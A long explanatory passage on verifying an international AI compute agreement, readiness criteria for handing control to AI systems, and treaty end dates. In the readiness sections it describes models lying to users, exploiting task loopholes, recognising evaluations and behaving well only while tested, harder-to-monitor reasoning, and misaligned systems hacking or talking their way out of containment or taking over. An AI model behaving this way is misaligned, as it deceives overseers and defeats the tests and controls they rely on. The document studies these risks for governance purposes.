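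The formula assumes that repeating a segment reliably exposes a lie. Baker and colleagues warn that a company might be able to fabricate records of training it never did that still pass the test, and inspectors would need further tests to detect this. Even a perfect match would only show that the declared run could have produced the model. The company could have done other work on other chips at the same time.

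The chips could instead keep the record themselves. Many chips already have "secure boot", which lets them start only with approved system software. That software could make each chip sign a certificate of the code and data it had used. This would give inspectors the most direct view of the work, but they would have to trust the chip's security. Baker and colleagues describe the track record of such features as mixed at best. In 2020, for example, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Hardware flaws usually can't be fixed after manufacture.

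To answer the second question, inspectors have to test the declared model, data and code against the rules. They might check whether the model helps people make weapons, or search the training data for forbidden biological sequences. The company will not want to hand over its model. The inspectors will want to keep their test questions secret, because a company that knew them could train the model to pass.

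"Confidential computing" is designed for this situation. Each side encrypts its material so that only an agreed program on a particular chip can read it, and the chip releases only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted safety tests of this kind with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that current versions do not work across several AI chips at once. These versions therefore suit small tests better than certifying a whole frontier run, though Nvidia has said it will add multi-chip support to later chips.

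### Looking for undeclared work at known sites

Inspectors look for undeclared computing by estimating how much computing a data centre did and subtracting what it declared. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing. Ansari reports that software using such data has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it on users trying to disguise their work.

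Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose monitors examine 1,000 jobs, of which 10 are undeclared training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of the undeclared runs and 5% of the other jobs. It flags nine or ten undeclared runs and about 50 other jobs, so only about one alarm in six is genuine. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then investigating the job, and only later demanding a temporary shutdown of the cluster or imposing partial penalties.

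Power meters provide a check that does not depend on the company's own records. At a site with 100,000 H100s, if inspectors can predict the power needed for the declared work to within 2% (an illustrative figure), up to 2,000 chips' worth of other work could go unnoticed. In a month those chips could do about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. That is twice MIRI's ceiling but only a five-hundredth of the limit in MacAskill's project, so the same meter could be precise enough to check MacAskill's limit but not MIRI's. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring misidentifies other work as AI training, and thinks regulators need such figures before they can rely on it.

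Network taps, devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips, would give more detail. Inspectors could compare the samples with the traffic the declared work should produce. The strongest versions need redesigned equipment around the chips, but companies could fit simpler ones to existing data centres.

The most direct measure would be a tamper-resistant counter inside each chip that records how many operations it performs. Nvidia's H100 already has performance counters, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and Ansari considers them the weakest option against someone determined to cheat.

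If inspectors found an undeclared run, they would still need to know who was responsible. Baker and colleagues propose requiring cloud companies and governments to report violations on their own premises or territory. A government that failed to report a large violation it should have noticed would itself come under suspicion.

### Finding undeclared sites

A chip registry is the main tool for answering the fourth question. It would track each chip from the factory to its destruction, so that inspectors could compare the number made with the number they find. This is practical for new chips because TSMC makes nearly all the leading ones. For chips sold before the registry began, inspectors would depend on sales records and the owners' honesty.

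A registry can also include location checks. A trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the reply. Since no signal can travel faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The system could confirm where a cooperating chip is, but if a chip did not reply, inspectors would know only that it was missing.

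Searches can also start from satellite images of buildings, as Epoch AI's *Data Centers* does. Inspectors can then visit a suspicious building and count the chips. Visits are the simplest tool and have the longest history in arms control, but inspectors first need to know where to go, and they cannot visit every site at once.

Employees and spies could help answer all four questions. A large project needs engineers, builders and suppliers, any of whom might report it. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence work, partly because states could start these with little preparation. They cannot say how effective these measures would be, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

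### The missing 1.5%

The AI Futures Project estimates that declarations and customer records would reveal about 98.5% of the world's stock of chips. The missing 1.5% would be equivalent to about 300,000 H100s.

The danger depends on whether someone can gather these chips and run them unseen. Some might be broken, and others might belong to hundreds of small owners who never registered them. Inspectors should worry about chips that one organisation controls and can power, cool and connect.

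A single site that large would be easy to notice. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that xAI's Colossus, the leading system in March 2025, drew 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips. At the same power per chip, 300,000 chips would draw 450 megawatts, over 40% of the capacity at New Carlisle, the largest site of late 2026.

Smaller sites are harder to find, but training a model across several of them requires the chips to exchange data over long distances. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised training run at about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. This makes scattered chips much less useful for now. The gap may narrow, since startups have already trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Ansari reports that it is unclear whether such methods can keep up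 with the frontier. If they could, inspectors would have to find a much larger share of the small sites.

The number of missing chips also depends on whose stock the 98.5% covers. Astral Codex Ten's introduction to Plan A applies it to China's chips, saying that the United States could be confident that at least that share is accounted for. If China has 10% of the world's stock, the missing 1.5% is only about 30,000 H100s, which would take about three months to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

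That level of confidence would be hard to reach in China. If smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, the Chinese government would have to find more than 95% of them to bring the missing share down to 1.5%, even with perfect records of every other chip. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from a Washington think tank, adds that detailed data on smuggling are hard to collect under existing laws. The 98.5% figure is a forecast by people who favour the plan, and no government has yet tried to count the chips. It seems plausible for chips in large commercial data centres but optimistic for smuggled ones.

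### What exists so far

Governments currently rely on companies' own figures. Ansari examined the rules in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical way of checking the training compute figures that developers report. His review covers 20 tools for monitoring, verification and enforcement, and sorts them by how close they are to use. The table gives the main examples.

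| Readiness in April 2026 | Tools |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud companies' records, rough power monitoring, physical inspection, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no new research | Chip registries, location checks by software, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Counters of operations inside chips, repeating samples of training, secure hardware that certifies a run, off-switches in chips |
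| Speculative | Joint cryptographic approval before a run can start, networking limits built into chips |

Ansari based the ratings on published work and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed. He concludes that the tools a treaty most needs are also the least developed. The "usable now" label needs care, because inspectors can visit a data centre today but the most demanding audits are not yet feasible, in the judgment of Miles Brundage and colleagues, whom Ansari cites. Those audits would combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception.

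Features inside chips would take longest. Ansari relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough chips. Work that began at the end of 2026 would therefore finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Until then, a treaty would have to cover millions of chips without these features.

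Alexander's estimate for Plan A's monitoring technology is much shorter, at one or two years, and comes from the plan's supplement on verification. He says he has recommended grants to organisations building the technology, so he knows the work but also has a stake in it. The two estimates conflict less than they appear to, because monitoring equipment attached to existing data centres does not require new chips. *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further work from the plan's side, describes the capacity to fit such equipment as partly in progress.

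Attaching monitoring equipment would also be cheaper than replacing chips. In their summary of Kokotajlo's interview with 80,000 Hours, Rodriguez and Cox report that the first hardware would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre. For the $32 billion Stargate Abilene site, that is $32 million to $320 million. Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million insecure H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Nobody has bought this monitoring equipment at scale, so its price is a guess, but even at ten times the estimate, verification would not be expensive compared with the data centres.

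The bigger uncertainty is how long the equipment will take to develop. One or two years might be enough to build equipment that works when everyone cooperates. Baker and colleagues think states could probably still get around both built-in and attached devices until researchers make substantial progress. They want hostile experts to attack the designs before anyone relies on them.

Chips may not need perfect protection against tampering. Ansari argues that a state's specialists could open and alter individual chips, but could not plausibly do this to thousands. He would accept seals and inspections that reveal tampering afterwards, like those the IAEA uses for nuclear material. A flaw inserted during design or manufacture is a more serious threat, because it would affect every chip of that type.

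### Inspecting without taking secrets

Answering the first two questions requires access to model weights, training methods and users' data, which AI companies guard most closely. A rival government's inspectors could steal them, and a monitoring device could contain hidden functions for spying or sabotage. The location of a data centre is less sensitive. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

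One solution is a small, guarded cluster for checking samples. The inspectors provide the chips and protect them from interference, while the company controls everything that leaves the room. Large amounts of data can go in, but only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail", comes out. Both sides would use monitoring devices with the same simple, public designs, scan the devices before installation and take a random few apart.

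Limiting the output protects a model much better than it protects an idea. Suppose 1,000 bits a second leaked from the room despite these precautions. A model with 1 trillion parameters, stored at eight bits each, would take about 250 years to leak. A page of notes describing a new training method, at roughly 20,000 bits, would take 20 seconds.

Such a leak would be more serious under some proposals than others. Plan A would have companies publish their training methods, so inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal. MIRI's halt would suppress research into better methods, so an inspector who leaked one could help undermine the agreement.

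Researchers are trying to design a system for governments that do not trust each other's chips. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes network taps and random checks in rooms with no outside connection. It separates the fast chips that repeat the work from much simpler security devices, which each side could examine more easily. It gives zero-knowledge proofs as a possible alternative. These use cryptography to prove that a computation was correct without revealing its contents, but they are still too inefficient for large training runs. According to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, researchers working on the problem had mostly agreed on a minimum version of the system but were still finalising the technical publications.

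Until such a system works, governments can make up for missing technology by giving inspectors more access. An expert who can read the code and question the engineers needs fewer devices, but also learns more secrets. A government that wanted an agreement quickly would probably have to risk exposing more secrets than one that could wait for better equipment.

Military computing is the hardest case. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds workable ways to verify many agreements but expects severe political resistance to detailed rules on AI in mobile devices such as weapons. A treaty about large data centres could leave out weapons, but exempting military data centres would be harder because inspectors could not tell whether the chips inside were analysing intelligence or training a forbidden model. Exempting 1.5% of the world's chips for military use would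 put another 300,000 beyond inspection, and these would already be in clusters, with a government paying for their power.

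## What must be shown before control is transferred?

Verification can show whether members are keeping the rules of an interim regime. Before they end the regime, they also need evidence that whoever receives control is ready for it. A readiness criterion specifies that evidence. The right evidence depends on the recipient, because an inspectorate, a company and an AI system can fail in different ways.

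### Evidence for each recipient

Before taking over from the interim body, a permanent institution would need verification that works, decision rules that its members regard as legitimate, and secure funding. Outsiders could test the verification directly. For example, members could hide 20 clusters of chips as a drill. Inspectors who usually find fewer than 86% of such clusters would have less than a 5% chance of finding all 20. Outsiders could also check from the institution's accounts whether it could keep paying inspectors if its largest contributor left. Legitimacy is harder to demonstrate. Ratification shows that governments accept the voting rules on paper, but the real test is whether a powerful member complies after losing a vote.

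Returning control to states and companies would first require approved safety cases, security strong enough to protect the models, and regulation that governments can enforce. In Scholefield and colleagues' version of a safety case, the developer models how each hazard could lead to harm and aims to show that the risk stays below the regulator's maximum.

Security and management are easier to judge than models, because other dangerous industries already audit them. At nuclear facilities, IAEA teams review procedures and interview staff to find out whether they put safety first, and AI auditors could do the same. A regulator could show that it can enforce its rules by citing a training run that it refused and that did not go ahead.

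Before handing control to AI systems, people would need a way to take it back and evidence that the systems pursue the intended goals even when unobserved. That evidence is the hardest to get. Training automatically adjusts hundreds of billions or even trillions of weights, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can say with certainty why a model made a particular choice or how it would act in situations unlike its training. Auditors cannot examine a model's goals the way they can read a company's procedures.

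### What the proposals ask for

MIRI's halt would last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues leave the details open but suggest four possible conditions:

- Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, has a years-long record of solving its problems.
- Researchers agree that their methods for aligning superintelligence work.
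- Strong controls prevent misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.
- A globally monitored project carries out further development with due caution.

Governments could add their own conditions, for example on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues prefer conditions to a date because they think a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might also be too short.

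Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty with a narrower test, under which developers would have to convince the AI safety institutes that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk. The treaty does not quantify unacceptable risk, but its drafters cite American nuclear regulators' goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year.

Plan A includes a pause for alignment research before any handoff of authority to AI systems. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander writes that governments would make the handoff only once they were very certain that the systems were fully aligned. This is his own account, and the AI Futures Project has not officially endorsed it.

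The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support for development and broad scientific consensus that it can proceed safely.

The table grades these conditions by whether an outsider, such as a government with no frontier developers of its own, could tell that they had been met.

| Proposal | Condition | Recipient of control | Could an outsider tell? |
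|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's halt | Years-long record of solving alignment problems | Monitored project | Partly, if researchers name the problems in advance |
| MIRI's halt | Agreement that alignment methods work | Monitored project | Partly, through surveys |
| MIRI's halt | Controls on misuse and spread | Monitored project | Partly, through audits and staged attacks |
| MIRI's halt | A globally monitored project exists | Monitored project | Yes |
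| Scholefield and colleagues' treaty | No unacceptable risk | Companies | No, unless the treaty sets a figure and a way to measure it |
| Plan A | Near-certainty that AI systems are aligned | AI systems | No |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus | States and companies | Partly, through surveys |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Strong public support | States and companies | Yes, once someone decides what share counts as strong |

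Surveys can measure scientific consensus. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. A treaty could, for example, require that share to fall below 5%. The survey's organisers would still have to decide who counts as an expert, and many of the best-informed people work for companies that want to resume training.

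A consensus can also be wrong. The conditions outsiders can check most easily, such as public support or the existence of a monitored project, are weak evidence of whether a particular AI system is safe. Alignment is the most important condition for a handoff, and outsiders could judge it only from tests and research they might not be able to repeat.

MIRI's condition about a track record would be more useful if researchers published in advance a list of failures they meant to eliminate, then let outsiders check the results several years later. Scher and colleagues mention two suitable candidates. Current models sometimes lie to their users and sometimes exploit loopholes in a task instead of doing it properly, although developers have tried hard to stop both.

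### What does a passed test prove?

Suppose a safety test passes 90% of safe systems and 10% of unsafe ones. Suppose also that, before the test, a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Then a pass gives 90% confidence that the system is safe:

(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9

The confidence a pass gives depends on how likely the system was to be safe before testing. If only one system in ten were safe, a pass would give 50% confidence that the system is safe.

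The answer also depends on how many attempts the developer gets. If an unsafe system takes the test five times, with independent results, the chance that it passes at least once is:

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

A safe system would almost certainly pass at least once in five attempts. If the developer reported only that the system had passed, the regulator's confidence should therefore be about 71%, not 90%.

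The regulator could fix this by making developers register every attempt and requiring four passes out of five. About 92% of safe systems would meet that standard, but fewer than one in 2,000 unsafe systems would. If a system were equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, meeting the standard would reduce the chance that it was unsafe to about 1 in 2,000. That is much better than 1 in 10, but American regulators want the chance of reactor damage to be at most 1 in 10,000, and an unsafe superintelligence could do far more harm than a damaged reactor.

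All of this assumes that the results are independent, which they would not be if a system could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. Suppose half of all unsafe systems can do this every time. A single pass then gives 62% confidence, and four passes out of five raise it only to 65%, so more testing of the same kind would barely help.

Models have started to recognise when they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts. The best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect record scores 1. Evaluators can no longer assume that a model will behave the same way outside a test, although it may do so even if it recognises the test. They would need to disguise their tests well enough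 to fool the model.

Evaluators can also read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and check whether it mentions the test or a plan to deceive. This method has become less reliable too. OpenAI found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of 2026, was harder to monitor than that of earlier models. Plan A would depend on readable reasoning during its pause. Alexander expects developers to keep reasoning readable once they no longer have to race. That is plausible, but they would have to give up any efficiency that unreadable reasoning offered.

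Tests can also become too easy to measure the most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. In May 2026 it estimated at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its current tasks cannot reliably measure anything longer. If a treaty allowed models that could manage 20-hour tasks but not 60-hour ones, METR could not use these tasks to determine reliably whether a model was allowed.

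### From "cannot" to "would not"

The simplest safety case argues that a system is unable to do serious harm. Scholefield and colleagues cite Marie Buhl and others, who suggest that early safety cases may use tests to show that a system lacks some dangerous ability, while later ones may use mathematical models or formal proofs. Anthropic argued from inability for Claude Opus 4.6, judging that the model probably could not carry out significant subtle sabotage without often making it obvious. A reader quotes the passage in the discussion of *Types of Handoff to AIs*, a 2026 draft by Kokotajlo. Such arguments stop holding as models improve, and a test on which models already get the top score cannot show when that happens.

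Plan A's pause rests on a different argument, that people could contain the AI systems even if they were hostile. In Alexander's description, the systems would run in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model's weights over the network would take decades. Guards would search people for USB drives as they came and went. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch everything the contained systems did and report anything suspicious to people. Researchers would also deliberately build some misaligned systems under strict containment and test whether they could hack or talk their way out.

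Outsiders could check much of this themselves by measuring the connection or hiring experts to attack the site. But containment can justify only the pause. Alexander accepts that containment would not hold a superintelligence, and a handoff would remove many of the controls anyway. People would then need to know that the systems would not misuse their freedom.

Plan A would have the contained systems do most of the research needed to establish this. Researchers would first get what useful work they could from systems they did not trust, and use it to build systems they could rely on to do honest alignment research. They would then put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem. In the best case, this would produce a more mathematical kind of AI that could be proved to be aligned, or at least willing to accept correction.

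Scher and colleagues doubt that AI systems can do this job. The first systems able to help might not be able to solve the problem quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous to build. People might also fail to get honest work out of misaligned systems. Scher and colleagues accept that the approach might succeed if developers were far more cautious than they are today, but call relying on it an "irresponsible gamble".

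Even honest AI systems could produce research faster than people can check it. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario, reports its authors' view that smarter systems might not speed up the work, because people would have to hold them back until they understood the research well enough to know that it was correct. The problem would be worse for a foreign regulator, which would have to review the output of billions of AI researchers after the fact. The regulator would probably need its own AI systems for this, and would then have to show that they were trustworthy.

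If alignment remained unsolved, governments could look for an approach that does not require trusting AI. The alignment roadmap considers whole brain emulation, or running copies of human minds on computers. One of its authors guesses, with "very low confidence", that this might take three to five years with powerful AI systems and an enormous budget.

Waiting also carries risks, and Alexander gives several reasons to finish within a decade or two. The agreement could collapse, or a hidden project could catch up. Chips and algorithms might improve until a university's computers could train a dangerous system, and every year would bring some risk of nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He thinks most of these pressures would ease after a handoff to aligned systems, which could then take until 2100, if necessary, to make superintelligence safe.

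The alignment roadmap shows how such pressure can weaken a readiness criterion. It deals mainly with a responsible company that leads its rivals by 1 to 12 months and has no treaty to protect it. The company would stop at the lowest level of ability at which AI systems could replace humans in AI research and safety work. It would then spend most of its lead making the systems trustworthy and hand off to them, even if substantial risk remained. According to the roadmap, a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result. An international pause could provide years instead of months. However, Scher and colleagues expect that leaders who feared a secret project might one day have to weigh the risk of such a project against the risk of abandoning the halt and building superintelligence themselves.

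### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Kokotajlo's draft distinguishes two kinds of handoff. In a trust handoff, people give AI systems enough power that the systems could take over if they chose to. In a decision handoff, AI systems make the important decisions in practice, even if a person formally approves them. Kokotajlo compares a decision handoff to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is law, but studying the vizier is the better way to predict whether the kingdom will go to war.

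Before handing over trust, people need to know that the AI systems will be honest and obedient. They also need to know that the systems have good judgement and suitable goals before handing over decisions. A charity's board might be sure that a candidate for chief executive would never lie to it, but still reject her because she would take the charity in the wrong direction.

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (Greenblatt and Stastny, 2026) looks at the more demanding case, in which AI systems do nearly all the work of building their successors, managing outside threats and setting strategy. Greenblatt and Stastny argue that the systems must not be scheming against people and must be effective at key tasks, such as aligning the next generation of AI and gaining more time to do so. This takes wisdom as well as skill, and ordinary tests measure wisdom poorly because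 examiners need to know the right answer, which they often do not on questions of strategy. People could also defer to AI on some tasks and keep control over others, which would let them build up a record before deferring on everything.

Kokotajlo expects powerful actors to trust AI systems too early and hand decisions over to them too late. People can come to trust these systems without ever deciding to, as the systems take on more research, security and advisory work. A treaty that set conditions for "the handoff" might therefore fail to cover this gradual transfer.

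One reader of the draft objects that the idea of a trust handoff is too vague. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but we wouldn't normally say the shareholders had handed over trust. If any heavily automated economy counts as a trust handoff, people could argue endlessly about whether one had happened. The reader would rather ask how much oversight remains and how far power is concentrated in a single AI. Kokotajlo found the objection helpful and was open to other terms. The reader's questions are more practical for a treaty because inspectors could look for answers. For instance, they could find out how many independently built systems would have to conspire before people lost control.

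Governments would also have to test their ability to reverse a handoff before AI systems have enough power to take over, because after that people could regain control only if the systems allowed it. They could, for example, switch the systems off for a month and run essential services without them. This would require people who still knew how to run those services. *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that societies would have to maintain human skill in decision-making when it seemed least necessary, and says that how to do this is an open question.

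### Who would decide?

Under the treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose, the AI safety institutes would decide whether a model was safe enough. But the most thorough tests require full access to the model and security clearance, which an institute may have only for models developed in its own country. The institutes would then have to accept each other's results, so the United States would rely on a Chinese institute's verdict on a Chinese model.

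Plan A does not give the decision to any particular body. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project, argues that the plan is only half an agreement because it explains in detail how each country could destroy the other's compute, but not how they would settle a dispute before it came to that. In the scenario, governments ban a training practice when most countries consider it unsafe, "weighted by bargaining clout". The critique responds that treaties are supposed to replace this kind of bargaining with rules, as the World Trade Organization's dispute procedure was meant to do.

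The critic suspects that the gap is no accident, because any rule that suited the United States would tend not to suit China, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote. There is also no clear signal of a dangerous step in AI comparable to a missile launch, which both sides know radar can detect. Experts would probably have to confirm that the step was dangerous, and they would be prone to disagree.

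One of the plan's authors answers that the team debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design. He argues that public research and the threat to compute would improve on the present situation even if governments had to improvise case by case. The critic responds that the lack of structure would deter governments from signing, because each would place its economy at the mercy of a rival that might use the threat for reasons unrelated to AI safety.

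Improvising is a poor way to approve a handoff, which governments might be unable to undo. It may be good enough for a dispute about a training method, which they can ban one year and permit the next. The plan's list of possible failures includes regulators who defer too much to companies and leaders who underestimate the risks in a safety case because they want the project to succeed. Naming the judges and the required majority in advance would not remove those biases, but it would make it harder for one leader to act on them.

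MIRI's halt faces the opposite complaint. The Executive Council would have to agree to lift the restrictions, but supporters of Plan A say the halt includes no plan for reaching that point. They argue that safety research goes faster when researchers can study capable systems and use them as assistants, so a halt that withholds such systems could delay the discoveries that would allow it to end.

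Defenders of the halt reply that an international body could make exceptions for safety research and relax the rules once developers produced credible safety cases. They think it would be artificial to specify more now, because those who make the decision will know much more. Supporters of Plan A question how much disagreement would remain, because a body that approved new systems one safety case at a time would be running something close to Plan A.

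MIRI's draft and Plan A still differ on timing and the burden of proof. Under MIRI's draft, the halt would continue unless the United States and China agreed that development was safe. Under Plan A, outside the agreed pause, a company could generally proceed unless a major power objected strongly enough to stop it. MIRI's rule is safer if governments are likely to approve a dangerous system by mistake. It also gives each country a veto over ending the halt, which either could use to protect an advantage or extract a concession. MIRI can reasonably leave the technical standard to later experts, but its draft could already specify who would review the evidence and how often the Council had to consider it.

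### The objection to any handoff

Some people think no evidence would justify handing control to AI systems. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in "Superintelligence is Arriving," an essay published on 22 November 2026, that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," VOA reports. He called instead for technology that gives people more autonomy. He also found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence 1,000 times more capable than they are in every field. If he is right on both points, nobody should build such a system, and there is no use in setting a readiness criterion for handing control to it.

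An essay from Forethought on whether AI systems should make high-stakes moral decisions discusses several worries besides alignment. The systems might not reflect enough on ethics. A handoff might help someone seize power or permanently fix one set of values in place. Some mixture of human and AI decisions might also work better than a full handoff. A test of obedience would not settle these questions, since an AI system could perfectly obey a dictator.

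The main argument for a handoff is that leaving people in control may be worse. Kokotajlo suggests that the United States and China might trust suitably designed AI systems to enforce an agreement even if neither trusts the other to keep it. In Alexander's description of Plan A, the systems would control only what he calls the "sovereignty layer" of government. Presidents and party leaders would still run day-to-day policy, but if one of them tried to launch nuclear missiles for no reason, an AI system could refuse. This transfer is much smaller than the one Wang rejects, but it would still give AI systems the final say over the most destructive weapons, so a mistake about the systems' goals could be fatal.

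The American and Chinese governments have so far leaned towards keeping people in charge. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI, VOA reports, but no written statement from their talks included this. Such a rule might allow an AI system that could only refuse a launch, since a person would still have to give the order.

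But the rule would not prevent decisions from passing gradually to machines. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank in Washington, warns that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments clearly define which decisions must stay with people. An officer could approve every recommendation within seconds and still count as "involved", even if no one had tested whether the system was fit to decide.

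## Should the arrangement end on a fixed date?

Governments could agree on what evidence they need before they transfer control, then wait decades for anyone to produce it. A sunset clause would limit the wait, because it ends a rule or an institution on a stated date unless the members renew it. The main proposals range from a time limit of about ten years to no limit. Their dates serve quite different purposes, so comparing only the number of years would be misleading.

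### Four horizons

MacAskill's draft treaty for a joint AGI project, published by Forethought, sets a deadline for negotiation. Members would have to make "definitive arrangements" within five years of the development of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. They would have until 2037 if the project built AGI in 2032, and until 2045 if it built AGI after 2040 or not at all.

The five-year period starts only when someone decides that AGI exists. MacAskill would give that decision to an expert committee if necessary, but experts could argue for years about whether a system met his definition. The draft doesn't specify who appoints the committee. Appointments are not on its list of major decisions, which suggests that the United States, with 52% of the equity, could make them alone and so influence when the five years begin.

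Plan A's 2040 date is an estimate. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the plan, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. In Alexander's account for Astral Codex Ten, the handoff depends on evidence that the AI systems are aligned, which the AI Futures Project guesses might arrive around 2040. A delay in that evidence would delay the handoff.

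ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* proposes a first set of policies that, if governments carried them out correctly, should prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. A second phase would build international oversight that does not collapse over time, and a third would develop the science needed to keep very capable AI under human control. The twenty years are a minimum for the first policies to achieve rather than an end date for oversight.

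Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose a halt with no end date. They include review conferences every three years, which could not end the agreement, and think these might need to be more frequent because AI changes so fast. A member could withdraw if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, wording borrowed from arms control treaties. After it withdrew, other members could still attack its data centres if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence.

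### Why set a date?

A fixed end date makes an agreement easier to join. A government that gives up frontier training for five years can estimate what it will lose and tell its companies and voters when the restriction will end. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their first major agreement on strategic weapons, in 1972, to five years, according to Just Security's *Arms Control After New START*.

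An end date also limits abuse, because the institution has to justify itself to its members to be renewed. Without one, it can stay in power simply because nobody acts. A date also forces members to decide. Under MIRI's draft, if China wanted to lift the halt and the United States didn't, the American government could ignore the question for years. A scheduled vote would at least make it refuse in public and give reasons.

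Supporters of Plan A also argue that treaties end whether or not anyone plans for it. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* quotes the scenario, which notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons fell apart after thirty years. The scenario favors resuming AI development early under good conditions over resuming it later in a chaotic race. Alexander adds that the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years.

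The longer an agreement has to last, the more likely it is to collapse before its term ends. If the yearly risk of collapse stays the same, an agreement with a 50% chance of surviving for ten years has only a 25% chance of surviving for twenty. To have an 80% chance of lasting the twenty years that *A Narrow Path* proposes, an agreement would need a yearly risk of collapse of about 1.1%.

This is a good reason to finish the safety work quickly, but a weaker reason to write a date into the treaty, because an agreement with a ten-year term can still collapse in its fourth year. Plan A makes a similar distinction in discussing a complete halt, which it calls Plan S. It argues that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within a decade or so, and that the best versions accept this from the start: the world stops making frontier AI more capable, spends several years planning a safe way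 forward, and then resumes. That requires a plan for resuming, but not necessarily a deadline.

### What members do as the date approaches

The obvious objection to a fixed date is that the safety work may not be finished by then. Nobody knows how hard alignment is, so any number of years is a guess. Elapsed time also doesn't measure progress, since researchers might achieve more in five years with capable systems to study than in ten years without them.

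Scher and colleagues argue for preparing a long halt because leaders could always shorten it if the problem turned out to be easier than expected. Extending a short one would be harder, since companies and governments would have planned for it to end. But shortening MIRI's proposed halt would require the consent of both the United States and China, so it might be less flexible than they suggest.

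Members can also wait out a temporary rule. A company that expects to resume frontier training in five years has a reason to keep its research team together, design its next model on paper and do no more than the inspectors require. A government might delay declaring its chips if it thought the register would soon disappear.

The temptation to cheat grows as a fixed end date approaches. Suppose each remaining year of the agreement is worth one unit to a state, and breaking it before anyone else does is worth three. With ten years left, the state would give up ten units to gain three, so it complies. With two years left, it would give up only two, so it cheats. The other members can make the same calculation and may decide to move first, which gives everyone a reason to cheat even earlier. Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction.

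If an agreement has no end date and a 10% chance of collapsing each year, its members can always expect about ten more years of it, however long it has already lasted. With a fixed end date, the remaining years run down, so members have less to lose by cheating as the deadline approaches. They would still have something to lose in the final years if they expected a successor agreement.

States would also prepare to race. A data centre takes time to build, so a government that wanted to train a huge model on the first day after expiry would start building well before it, adding to the compute overhang. The danger of the deadline therefore depends on how much hardware the regime leaves in place. MIRI would let owners keep their existing chips, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge the concern that a country could use them to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If members instead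 dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. The effects of expiry would then be much less sudden, but people would have lost most of the AI services they use now.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In 2026 OpenAI tried both a fixed end and a conditional one on a small scale, when it paused training after security incidents involving its own AI agents. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. In September it paused training again and said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards.

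Anyone could check the first promise against a calendar, but only OpenAI could judge the second, because the company would choose the safeguards and decide how confident it had to be. A condition fits the purpose of a pause better than a date does, since it is hard to predict how long safeguards will take. But a company that pauses while its competitors keep training has a strong commercial reason to become confident soon. An international regime that copied the September rule would need someone other than the developer to confirm that the safeguards worked.

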